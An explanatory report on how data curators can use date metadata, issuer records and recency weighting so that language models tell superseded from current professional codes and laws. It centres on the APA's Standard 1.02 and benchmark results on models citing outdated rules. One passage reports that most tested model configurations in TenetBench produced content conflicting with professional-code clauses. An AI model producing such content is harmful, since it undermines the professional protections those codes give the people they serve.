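# Date metadata and recency weighting of normative text in pretraining data curation

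## Old and new codes in one training corpus

Professional bodies sometimes amend their codes, but the earlier versions stay on the web, and a language model trained on all of them may reproduce a withdrawn rule as if it still applied. Data curators, who select and prepare the text a model trains on, can apply two tools to normative text, which is text about what people ought to do, such as codes of ethics, professional guidelines, rules, and commentary on them. Date metadata record when a document was written and, for a code or rule, when it came into force. Recency weighting gives newer documents more influence on the model than older ones.

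Models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining. A training program takes a passage from the corpus, the very large body of text the curators have assembled, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Some models are instead trained on the same principle to fill in blanks in the middle of a passage. The calculation does not depend on whether a sentence is true or still in force.

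### How documents lose their dates

Large corpora consist mainly of web pages. Programs called crawlers follow links and save a copy of each page they reach, producing a snapshot of part of the web. Many developers rely on snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a new one every month or two. A curator merges many snapshots, keeps only the main text of each page, filters out spam, removes duplicates, and adds books, papers and other collections.

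A document's date can be lost at several points in data preparation. A crawler records the day it copied a page, so a page unchanged since 2004 can carry a crawl date of 2026. Text extraction often discards the headers and footers that contain publication dates. Any dates that survive usually stay outside the training text. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) observed that language-model training generally ignores such metadata.

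### Standard 1.02 and its two wordings

The American Psychological Association has published an ethics code since 1953. Members who break its enforceable standards can lose their membership, and licensing boards may also sanction them. Standard 1.02 of the code covers conflicts between a psychologist's ethical duties and the law.

The 1992 version required psychologists to make known their commitment to the code and resolve conflicts between the code and the law responsibly. *Amending the Ethics Code* (2011), on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, recounted why practitioners objected. Judges unfamiliar with the code would order psychologists to submit clients' raw test data and therapy notes in court, and psychologists who refused risked jail or a fine. The governing council of the American Psychological Association therefore added an exception to Standard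 1.02 in the *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002). If the conflict proved unresolvable, psychologists could now "adhere to the requirements of the law, regulations, or other governing legal authority". A parallel sentence in the code's Introduction included a proviso about basic principles of human rights that Standard 1.02 lacked.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration used abusive interrogation techniques and defended them as lawful. Critics feared that a psychologist who had helped with an interrogation could cite Standard 1.02 as a defence. Physicians for Human Rights dated its campaign against the permission to 2006 in its 2010 press release, *American Psychological Association Closes Loophole in Ethics Code*. A contributor to Psychiatric Times' *Detainee Interrogations* disagreed with the critics, replying that the drafters had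 valid court orders in mind and that the standard provided "no defense to torture".

The American Psychological Association's council deleted the permission and added a prohibition in February 2010. The association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) contains the amended text and the date of each change.

| | 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 | 2010 wording of Standard 1.02 |
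|---|---|---|
| Adopted | August 21, 2002 | February 20, 2010 |
| Effective | June 1, 2003 | June 1, 2010 |
| What psychologists do first | Make known their commitment to the code and take steps to resolve the conflict | Also clarify the nature of the conflict, and take reasonable steps consistent with the code's principles and standards |
| If the conflict remains | They may follow the law | No permission to follow the law |
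| Human rights | No mention | Nobody may ever use the standard "to justify or defend violating human rights" |

The 2017 edition of the APA's ethics code gets its year from a change to Standard 3.04 that barred psychologists from taking part in torture. A curator who used that year for Standard 1.02 would date its current wording more than six years too late.

The APA is also rewriting the whole code. A three-month public comment period on a draft closed in March 2025 and drew thousands of comments, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology's *Ethics* page. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) expected the task force to work through the comments and then release a second draft for further comment. The American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for its August 2026 convention, still listed a session on the "current draft", so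 the 2010 wording appears to remain in force as of October 2026.

The 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 gives psychologists permission to follow the law when they have tried and failed to resolve a conflict between the law and the Ethics Code, and the 2010 wording does not. A question meant to distinguish the two wordings has to be this narrow. Whether a psychologist could have cited the standard in defence of torture is a poor test, because people disputed the answer even while the 2002 wording applied. A court order for test data is also a poor test, because Standard 9.04 separately lets psychologists hand over such data when a court requires it.

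### What a crawler collects

Copies of the 2002 code remained online after the amendment. An Illinois psychology website offers the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code Of Conduct 2002* (2002), and University College Cork has the same text among its ethics forms. These copies have a year in the title. A University of Colorado page headed only "Ethics Code" reproduces a still older edition of the association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct*. A specialist could recognise its age from the numbering, because the rules on resolving ethical issues are in section 8 instead of section 1, but a filtering program could use this difference only if someone had built it in.

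A date shown on a page may be the wrong one. Research in Molecular Medicine's journal page *Ethical Principles for Psychological Research* (2024) reproduces the American Psychological Association (APA) code under the line "Last update: 2024/10/1", which is the date of the web page. BioEdge's *No more violations of human rights, say US psychologists* reports the 2010 amendment on a page headed "January 15, 2026". In the District of Columbia health department's scan of the APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010), the adoption year appears as "20 10", which a simple date parser would have trouble reading. News stories also use relative dates. Inside Higher Ed reported that the APA had announced the change "last week", and CounterPunch's *The Battle Over Informed Consent* (2010) said it began "in June". Neither phrase can be converted to a full date without the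 page's publication date. The CounterPunch article also quotes the old and new wording one after the other, so no single version label would fit it.

Text extraction can create a rule that never existed. *2010 Amendments to the 2002 Ethical Principles of Psychologists* (2010), which announced the change in the journal of the American Psychological Association (APA), printed a clean version and a marked one with insertions underlined and deletions crossed out. Plain text loses both markings, so in the extracted notice the deleted permission to follow the law appears directly before the new sentence on human rights, as though both belonged to the standard. The APA's current edition, a 2017 pamphlet, reprints the marked version in an appendix, so a curator who kept only that edition would still be training the model on the 2002 permission.

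Commentary adds to the confusion. Knowt's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct*, a set of student notes on the 2017 edition, advises following legal standards if a conflict is unresolvable. This advice, including its human-rights proviso, matches the sentence that the APA deleted from the Introduction, so the student may have taken it from that appendix. Physicians for Human Rights announced in 2010 that the new language restored the 1992 version, which it said already ruled out using the standard to justify human-rights violations. But the 1992 wording that the Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care quotes has no such clause.

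Drafts also enter the corpus. A Kansas state website hosts the American Psychological Association's December 2024 draft, which has the same title as the code in force, although the APA has not adopted the draft.

Removing duplicates does not take into account which edition is in force. The 2002 and 2010 editions differ only at the end of the Introduction and in Standards 1.02 and 1.03, so a program that compares documents by their overlap in wording may treat them as one text and keep whichever it processed first. With a stricter threshold, it keeps both.

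### Averaging

When a model trains on conflicting, undated statements from different times, it ends up with low confidence in any of the correct answers, an effect Dhingra and colleagues call "averaging". The effect follows from how pretraining scores predictions.

Take the heading of Standard 1.02 and the clause that opens both wordings, up to the word "psychologists". In the 2002 wording the next word is "make" (known their commitment), and in the 2010 wording it is "clarify" (the nature of the conflict). Suppose that a corpus contains 300 copies of the old wording and 100 of the new, with identical text before the point where they part. These counts are invented for the arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to "make", and 1 − *p* the probability that it gives to "clarify". Pretraining minimises the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities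 that the model gave to the words that actually came next:

loss = −300 ln *p* − 100 ln(1 − *p*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = 300 / (300 + 100) = 0.75. The model minimizes its training loss, at about 225, when it reproduces the two wordings in proportion to their frequency. A model that almost always produced the wording in force, with *p* = 0.01, would have a loss of about 1,383, and training would push it back towards the old text.

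The wording a user sees depends on how the system chooses words from the model's probabilities. If it samples words according to their probabilities, about three answers in four begin with the 2002 wording. If it always takes the most probable word, every answer does, even though the model has also learned the minority wording. Dhingra and colleagues observed something similar in their undated model, which often answered with whichever name was more prominent in its training period. Their questions were about changing facts, such as which club a footballer plays for, so extending their finding to the wording of professional rules is an inference.

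The first word usually determines the rest, because once "make known" is in the context, the 2002 text is more likely to follow. The marked-up amendment is an exception because it starts like the 2010 wording but then includes the deleted permission. If 20 of the 100 newer copies came from that marked-up version, a model that began correctly would still continue with the permission one time in five.

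When contexts are indistinguishable, a model best meets the training objective by reproducing each wording in proportion to its frequency. Real documents often contain distinguishing clues, such as a mention of the 2010 amendment or the interrogation dispute, and the proportions may be quite different in documents with those clues. A model of limited size will also only approximate the proportions, and later training on conversations can shift its answers. The calculation still shows two things a curator can change: how often each wording occurs and what text accompanies it during training.

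### The interventions in order

A curator who wants a model to separate the two wordings of Standard 1.02 meets these tasks roughly in this order:

1. Decide which version should govern an answer. That depends on the query date, the point in time that a question is about: the APA judges a complaint by the code in effect when the conduct occurred, so a question about 2005 calls for the 2002 wording.
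2. Record the dates and the issuer (the body that adopted the code and can amend it), and link each copy and comment to the version it concerns.
3. Set sampling weights, the factors by which documents become more or less frequent in training. Lowering the weight of superseded versions changes the 300 and the 100 directly.
4. Choose the order of the data. A curator can leave it shuffled, present older documents before newer ones, or train separate models on separate periods.
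5. Place a date prefix such as "year: 2018" before each document, so that identical passages from different years no longer have identical contexts.
6. Add the issuer and the type of source in the same way, which distinguishes the APA's own text from a student's notes on it.
7. Work out how users should ask the trained model for the current standard, since a label that helped in training may do nothing for a question that lacks it.
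8. Test the model with questions whose answers differ between versions, asking about the past as well as the present. A model that has merely lost the 2002 wording would pass a test about today and fail one about 2005.

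## Which version should apply, and which one models choose

Always giving the newest version of a rule does not work for complaints about past conduct. To judge whether a model has picked the right version, a curator first needs a criterion that covers both past and present conduct.

### Choosing the applicable version

The rule has four steps:

1. Identify the issuer whose code binds the person the question is about.
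2. Find the query date. For a complaint this is the day of the conduct, for a request for advice it is today, and for a question about history it is the period the user names.
3. Take the version in effect on that date.
4. Check whether some other provision changes the result, such as a transitional clause or a regulation that cites an older version.

In step 3, an issuer's version *k* applies to a query date *q* when *e*ₖ ≤ *q* < *e*ₖ₊₁, where *e*ₖ is the date version *k* took effect. The latest version applies from its effective date onwards. For Standard 1.02 of the APA code, the 2002 wording applied from June 1, 2003 to May 31, 2010, and the 2010 wording has applied since. A psychologist who faced a conflict with the law in April 2010 was therefore still working under the 2002 wording. The APA's council had voted to change it two months earlier, so a curator who sorted versions by adoption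 date would choose the wrong one.

Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events occurred, even if a judge hears the case years later. Lawyers call this principle non-retroactivity. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of language models on Thai law, includes an example from 2014. An insured woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added siblings in 2015. A model that applies today's text would wrongly award the sister the money, even though it would cite the correct section number.

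### Exceptions to non-retroactivity

New law sometimes applies to events that happened before it took effect. China's Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage and other matters on January 1, 2021, and the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation on how to handle earlier events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the interpretation. By default, the older law governs those events. The Code applies instead if it better protects the parties' lawful rights, or if the older law had no provision on the point. A court may also draw on the Code's more detailed provisions in its reasoning while still deciding the dispute under the older law.

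A single case can also have several dates. Suppose two companies signed a contract in 2019, under the old Contract Law, and were still performing it in 2022. If they disagree about the 2022 performance, the Code applies. The curator's "query date" is the date of the event in dispute, and finding it may take some legal judgement.

An old rule can also still apply after it has been replaced. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) uses a distinction from legal theory between rules in force, which belong to the current legal system, and applicable rules, which officials must use for a given case. Its example is the Korean definition of a small or medium enterprise. New revenue ceilings took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old definition keep their status until March 31, 2018. A firm above the new ceilings could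 therefore still qualify in March 2017.

Bae compared a program encoding these rules with the status that Korean listed companies had disclosed in 10,901 annual reports. Adding that one transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. The provision is easy to find because the official publisher still prints it at the foot of the current decree, but readers have to work out that it stopped having any effect in 2018. Effective dates are a sound default for curators, but they do not capture provisions like this one.

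### An old version that another rule keeps binding

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research on people, dates from 1964. The association has revised it many times, most recently in 2024. For years the US Food and Drug Administration tied its rules to earlier versions.

Title 21, section 312.120 of the Code of Federal Regulations set the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would accept data from foreign drug trials run without a US investigational drug application. Researchers had to have followed either the Declaration of Helsinki or the law of the country where they worked, whichever protected participants more. The regulation reproduced the Declaration's 1989 text in full, and that copy did not change when the World Medical Association revised the original in 1996 and 2000. Among other changes,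 the 2000 revision added that participants should have access after a study to the best treatment it had identified. In 2008, the FDA replaced the reference to the Declaration with a standard of good clinical practice. Its separate regulation on foreign studies of medical devices, section 814.15, relied on the 1983 version until a new rule took effect in 2019.

In 2005, two versions of the Declaration applied, depending on who was asking. The World Medical Association stood by its 2000 text, with later clarifications, but a company submitting foreign drug data to the US agency had to consult the 1989 text. A curator who labelled the 1989 version only as "superseded" would have been right about the issuer's position but wrong about the company's obligations. Which version applies depends largely on how the citing rule is worded. A rule that cites a code "as amended" picks up each new version,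 but one that cites a particular version must itself be amended before a newer one applies.

### Two issuers with different codes

Dates cannot determine which rule applies when two bodies disagree and both codes are current. Under Standard 10.08 of the American Psychological Association's code, a psychologist may not begin a sexual relationship with a former client for at least two years after therapy ends, and after that only in the most unusual circumstances. The American Psychiatric Association, which has the same initials, considers such relationships with former patients unethical no matter how much time has passed. The applicable rule depends on the person's profession, so if a question does not reveal it, a good answer gives both rules or asks which profession is involved.

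Models often get the issuer wrong even when the prompt names the country. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with questions based on Australian codes for psychologists and psychiatrists. The prompts for the open-ended questions specified an Australian setting, but the models frequently referred to American organisations, and one answer gave the number of the US suicide prevention line. On the multiple-choice questions, telling the models to answer "in the context of Australia" changed each model's overall score by less than four percentage points. These were fairly small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

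### Questions about the past

Someone may want to know what a rule used to be, or when it changed. Answering "When did the APA remove the permission to follow the law?", for example, requires both wordings of Standard 1.02 and their dates.

A doctor reviewing a 2018 treatment decision needs the 2018 guideline, and anyone reading old court judgments needs the statutes in force at the time. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cited at least one provision since amended or repealed. For the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the sample go back to 1935, the figure was 67.1%.

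### The objection that a later date confers no moral authority

Newer rules are not always better, as Standard 1.02 shows. A model trained in 2004 to favour the latest version would have learned the permission that the APA later withdrew.

A curator can reply that the aim is only for the model to report correctly what each issuer holds and when. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which govern conduct, and secondary rules, which determine what counts as a valid rule and how rules change. Whether the APA's permission was in effect in 2005 is a question about secondary rules. Someone who thought the permission indefensible could answer it as accurately as someone who supported it, so a model that answers "yes, from June 2003 to May 2010" is not endorsing the permission.

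This reply works well for factual questions about a code. It is less complete as a defence of reweighting the training data, because a model also uses what it has learned when a user asks what they ought to do, and a rule's effective date doesn't settle whether the rule is good. If a curator lowers the weight of everything connected with the 2002 wording, criticism of the rule from those years becomes rarer along with the rule itself, and in this case the critics' arguments prevailed. A curator who accepts the reply therefore has a reason to keep old versions and the commentary on them in the corpus with their dates attached.

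### Applying new law to old events

Huang and colleagues built TALD-Bench (temporal applicable-law determination) to test whether models can tell which version of a statute governs a case. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The court had applied the Civil Code in half of them and one of the statutes it replaced in the other half. The model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to list the provisions that applied.

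The score is the number of provisions that the model cited in the correct version, divided by the number that either the model or the court cited. Suppose a court cited articles A, B and C of the old Contract Law. A model cites A correctly, gives B in its Civil Code form, omits C and adds an irrelevant article D. It matches one of four provisions and scores 25%. A model that always used the right version would still lose points for choosing the wrong articles, so comparing scores on old and new cases is more informative than either score alone.

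To limit costs, Huang and colleagues randomly drew 100 cases from each half, ran nine models on them, and repeated this four times with new samples. With reasoning turned on, all nine models scored above 70% on cases under the Civil Code and below 25% on cases under older law. The table gives results for seven of them, including old-law scores when the instructions contained a hint.

| Model | Civil Code cases (%) | Old-law cases (%) | Old law, weak hint (%) | Old law, strong hint (%) |
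|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6 | 9.2 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.7 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 43.5 |
| LegalOne-8B | 80.0 | 9.3 | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5 | 2.0 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8 | 2.8 | 38.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0 | 14.8 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Huang and colleagues classified each provision that a model had missed. In 69% to 94% of these errors, depending on the model, it had cited the Civil Code where older law governed. At most 14% were the reverse mistake, and in the rest the model had cited neither version of the law.

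Ignorance of the old statutes does not seem to be the main cause. In a separate quiz, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time about whether each of 50 provisions came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute. They all scored above 80% on another 16 questions about which law applies under stated conditions. Both quizzes were easier than the real task, since each question had only two options and the 50 provisions came from parts of the law that had changed substantially. Recognising an old article is also easier than recalling it.

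The hints provide better evidence. The weak hint told the model to consider when events happened, the law's temporal effect and retroactivity. The strong hint also briefly explained non-retroactivity and its exceptions. Neither included any statute text, yet Qwen3-80B's score on old-law cases rose from 2.8% to 51.2%. The model must already have been able to produce many of the old citations but did not do so until the instructions mentioned timing.

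The hints did not help every model. DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning turned off rose only from 1.3% to 8.0% with the strong hint. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, which had the best unprompted score on old law at 29.2%, dropped to 16.4%. Huang and colleagues tried the hints only on old-law cases. Because the strong hint prompts the model to consider whether the timing "requires applying the old law", a model that responded by citing old statutes indiscriminately would also have improved. Testing the same hints on Civil Code cases would show how much of the gain came from better judgement.

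Newer models narrow the gap between old-law and Civil Code cases but don't close it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.0% on old-law cases at medium reasoning effort, but 32.9% at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 27.9% and 32.3% on old-law cases at every setting, compared with about 70% on Civil Code cases.

Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in Korean law with a test that does not require recalling statutes. Each of their 100 questions on timing summarizes a real judgment and describes a later or earlier change in the law. The model chooses which of four combinations of when the act and the trial took place would allow a court to reach a similar conclusion. GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting was right 60% of the time when the law after the change governed, but 5.3% of the time when the law before the change governed. Guessing would achieve 25%, so in the second case it consistently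 chose a wrong option.

More reasoning improved scores here. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 49.3% on cases under the earlier law and 76.7% on cases under the later law. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% and 82.0% at low effort. But only eight of the 100 questions concern amended statutes. The rest involve constitutional rulings and changes in precedent, so the results are weak evidence about amendments specifically.

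### Giving outdated answers to current questions

Studies of medical knowledge mostly report the opposite problem. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence and updates its reviews as new trials appear. They found 512 questions on which the conclusion had changed. One was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for better trials, and in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, perhaps only slightly.

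Eight models labelled each treatment claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, using only what they had learned in training. They gave the outdated label in 32.0% to 40.6% of their answers, and random guessing among the three labels would give it about a third of the time. Six of the eight matched the old conclusions better than the new ones, mostly by small margins, while Llama 3.3 clearly matched the new ones better. The models date from 2023 to January 2025, and a review's conclusion about evidence differs from a guideline on what doctors should do.

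The more useful finding for a curator is that older reviews appeared more often in the training data of one of the models, OLMo 2. Its corpus is public, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often each review's title appeared in it. The average count fell almost steadily from older to newer publication years, since earlier reviews have had longer to collect citations and discussion. This real corpus has the same imbalance as the invented example of 300 old and 100 new copies of Standard 1.02. The imbalance also fits the separate finding that models trained on shuffled data tend to favour older facts.

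In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on clinical guidelines, which are closer to professional codes. They matched successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points that had changed. The options included the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 picked the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1%. Across the 14 models, the share of outdated answers ranged from 7.6% to 27.1%. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines instead of dropping at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this may be because newer guidelines appear less often in the training data.

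Guan and colleagues then asked for the older advice by changing the year in the question. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of the same models' accuracy on current advice. The researchers suggest this may be because models forget older guidance during training. Another possible explanation is that the models gave too little weight to the year and kept giving the current answer, which would resemble the behaviour in TALD-Bench. Search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on the older guidelines from 37.7% to 51.9% in the better of two set-ups.

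In a further experiment, Guan and colleagues tested when models place a change in advice by giving five of them the old and new recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that dated the change correctly would accept the old recommendation up to the revision and the new one afterwards. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the recommendations tested, GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, and the other three models for none. The standard is strict because it requires consistent answers across 27 years, but in most of GPT-5's failures the answers fluctuated without any clear transition.

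There is also some evidence that models give outdated answers about law. LawShift, a benchmark by Zhuo Han and colleagues, tests whether models that predict court judgments adjust when a statute changes. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, reviews LawShift and reports that the models' reasoning relied on legal concepts from their training data and did not reflect newly enacted provisions. Jung and colleagues also cite LawShift as showing that models often fail to adjust.

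Outdated advice can be hard for a user to spot. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from cancer care in which an old staging rule leads to the wrong treatment plan. It also warns that a model may support outdated advice with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard, so the explanation sounds convincing.

Supplying the new text does not fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions. They gave each model the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current advice. GPT-5 graded the answers. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but carried it through completely in only 77.9%. Many of the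 shortfalls were omissions, such as a missing condition on who should receive a treatment. In Qwen3-4B, the small model studied in detail, outright retention of old content was less common, at 5.9% of answers, and was most frequent, at 10.7%, when a revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation. Amendments to ethics codes often make changes of that sort, for example from "may" to "must".

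### Why the errors run in both directions

The legal and medical results look contradictory because the tests measure different things. The old-law cases in TALD-Bench concern past events, and a model fails if it treats them as questions about today. The medical questions are mostly about current advice, so models with weak knowledge of recent guidance get them wrong. A model could easily have both faults, and Guan and colleagues' results suggest that many do.

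The amount of text about each version probably matters too. The Civil Code was a major event in Chinese law, and it had been in effect for years by the time developers trained these models. A single revised guideline attracts far less discussion. That would explain why models mostly choose the newer law but often choose the older guideline, although Huang and colleagues did not count how often each statute appears in training data. They also suggest that reinforcement learning after pretraining may contribute to the preference for newer law, but they did not test this.

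Giving new versions more weight in training could reduce stale answers to current questions, but it would not help a model that ignores the date of the events, and it might make that fault worse. The gains from hints in TALD-Bench also suggest that part of the problem is how a model uses what it knows, which changing the pretraining data may not fix.

A model can use the wrong version and still answer correctly. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the right section of Thai law in either the version that applied or the current one. Reading the current text of an amended section lowered the average score by 0.25 points out of 10. The loss was 0.45 points when the amendment had changed the rule itself, but there was none when it had changed only the wording. When a repealed provision was missing, the score fell by 0.79 points. A curator with limited time would do well to start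 with repealed provisions and substantive changes.

### No test for professional codes

No published test appears to measure whether models distinguish current from superseded editions of a professional code of ethics, though several come close. Shen and colleagues tested models' knowledge of current Australian codes but did not compare editions. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for mental-health uses, includes ethical dilemmas based on the APA's five general principles. Those principles are too broad to distinguish the 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 from the 2010 wording.

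*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,433 generated requests, each of which conflicts with a particular clause in one of 15 Russian professional codes. Each code has a named issuer and a known adoption date. Eleven of the 14 model configurations tested produced the conflicting content for most of the requests. When the grading model was given a clause from a different profession's code, 91.3% of its findings of a violation disappeared, so its verdicts do depend on the clause it is given. The method could be adapted to compare editions of a code.

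Tests that take account of versions are rare in law too, even though amendments have official dates. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed 53 legal benchmarks and found that nine recorded which version of a statute an answer relied on. They conclude that none grades a model on the version, which seems too strong, because their list includes TALD-Bench, whose score depends on the version. A German benchmark of dated questions about statutes is similar.

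For professional codes, even the direction of the error is unknown. The 2010 wording of Standard 1.02 has been in effect for more than twice as long as the 2002 wording was, which should favour it. But the 2002 wording was central to a public controversy, and many articles about that dispute quote it.

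## Recording dates, issuers and links between versions

To find the version that applied on a given date, a curator needs the issuer and the effective date of every version. Web pages rarely supply both, so the curator has to attach a record to each normative document. People can fill in the records for the codes by hand, but far more pages copy or discuss those codes. Programs have to process these pages, and the programs make mistakes.

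### The record

The table shows the completed record for two copies of Standard 1.02. The first is in a reprint of the American Psychological Association's 2002 code on a Palo Alto University website. The second is in the association's 2017 pamphlet on an Alaska state website. The crawl dates are invented.

| Field | 2002 wording, Palo Alto copy | 2010 wording, Alaska copy |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | American Psychological Association | American Psychological Association |
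| Who must follow it | Members and student affiliates; others if a licensing board adopts the code | The same |
| Permanent name | apa-code/conflict-with-law | apa-code/conflict-with-law |
| Printed number | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Kind of text | Code, enforceable standard | Code, enforceable standard |
| Adopted | August 21, 2002 | February 20, 2010 |
| Effective | June 1, 2003 | June 1, 2010 |
| Ended | May 31, 2010 | No end known |
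| Status | Superseded | In force |
| Replaces | 1992 rule on the same conflict | 2002 wording |
| Date of this copy, and where it came from | September 2013, web address | 2017, copyright line |
| Crawl date | March 14, 2026 | March 14, 2026 |
| Last checked | October 7, 2026 | October 7, 2026 |

A single "date" field would not be enough. The 2002 code has an adoption date, an effective date and a publication date (December 2002, when the association's journal printed it). The Palo Alto copy adds a fourth date, 2013, which is unrelated to when the rule applied.

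Five values cover most cases in the status field: draft, adopted but not yet in force, in force, superseded, and withdrawn without a replacement. A code can be adopted months before it takes effect. The American Physical Therapy Association adopted a new code on July 14, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (APTA, 2025). The new code merged two earlier documents, one for physical therapists and one for their assistants, so the "replaces" field must be able to hold more than one entry.

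Sometimes that field should stay empty even though a newer code exists. The Psychology Board of Australia introduced a code of conduct on December 1, 2025. HPCA, the authority that supports health regulators in New South Wales, states in *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026) that the new code applies alongside the Australian Psychological Society's existing code of ethics. The two codes have different issuers, and a program that assumed the later one replaced the earlier would retire a code still in use.

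Commentary on a rule needs slightly different fields from the rule itself. It has a date of writing but no effective date, and it needs a link to the version it discusses. A 2009 article criticizing a rule's 2002 wording is not superseded when that wording is replaced, so a curator who copied the rule's status onto the article would be treating the criticism as withdrawn. An article that compares two versions needs a link to each.

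### A status for each provision

The 2010 edition of the ethics code is out of date because the APA amended Standard 3.04 in 2016 and issued a new edition, but the 2010 wording of Standard 1.02 is still in force. If a curator marked the whole 2010 edition as superseded and reduced its sampling weight, the model would train on fewer correct copies of the current Standard 1.02.

Issuers also repeal individual rules within a document. Law360's *ABA Law School Accrediting Arm Repeals Diversity Standard* (2026) reported that the American Bar Association council that accredits law schools voted on September 8, 2026 to remove Standard 206, on diversity and inclusion, with immediate effect. Only that standard's status changed to "withdrawn". A single status label for the whole document would have wrongly marked either the repealed rule as in force or all the others as withdrawn.

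A provision's printed number cannot link its versions, because a revision may give that number to a different provision. The American Psychological Association's December 2024 draft moves the rule on conflicts with the law from Standard 1.02 to 2.08 and gives 1.02 to "Professional Development". It also moves the ban on taking part in torture from 3.04 to 2.01 and makes 3.04 a rule about client testimonials. If the APA adopted this numbering, a program that matched provisions by number would record that the testimonials rule had replaced the ban on torture. The permanent name in the table avoids this error, but someone has to assign it.

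Provisions in one code can also differ in whether they are binding. Under the APA's code, the General Principles are aspirational and, unlike the standards, "do not represent obligations". Both kinds of text appear in the same file, so each provision needs its own "kind of text" field too.

A curator can record each provision's history once, in a central register, and link the copies to it. This avoids filling in a dozen fields for every provision of every copy, and correcting an effective date in the register corrects it for every copy.

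### How legal publishers handle versions

Legislatures amend statutes piece by piece, so legal publishers have developed standards for recording the changes. Akoma Ntoso is an XML format for legislation and other legal documents, which means that it labels the parts of a text in a way that programs can read. It separates four things that people loosely call "the document":

| Level | Meaning | Example |
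|---|---|---|
| Work | The code throughout its history | The APA's ethics code |
| Expression | Its text in one version and language | The English text effective January 1, 2017 |
| Manifestation | That text in one format | The PDF of the 2017 pamphlet |
| Item | A single copy | The PDF on the Alaska website |

Adoption and effective dates belong to the expression, and a crawl date belongs to the item. Many dating mistakes come from giving an item's date to an expression, as with the 2013 in the Palo Alto address. Akoma Ntoso also allows a provision to have two identifiers, one based on its current number and one that stays the same if the number changes.

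The European Legislation Identifier gives laws stable web addresses and standard metadata. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026), a survey of how computer systems retrieve law, points out that the scheme has separate properties for the date a law enters into force and the date it starts to apply. The two dates can differ when a legislature gives people time to prepare or makes a law retroactive. Most professional codes need only one effective date, but a second is useful when an issuer phases in its rules.

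De Martim also distinguishes valid time, when a rule has legal effect, from transaction time, when an official system recorded it. A curator's equivalent of transaction time is the "last checked" field. If a curator had recorded Standard 206 as in force on September 1, 2026, the entry would have been correct that day but wrong a week later. With the date of the check, anyone using the corpus could tell that the entry was out of date rather than mistaken when recorded.

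Amending statutes usually give only the new wording, so to recover the text as it stood on a past date, a curator has to apply every amendment up to that date in order. The notice *2010 Amendments to the 2002 Ethical Principles of Psychologists* likewise covers only the passages that changed. The American Psychological Association makes this easier than most legislatures do by reissuing the whole code, so a curator can take the full text from its editions and check it against the notices.

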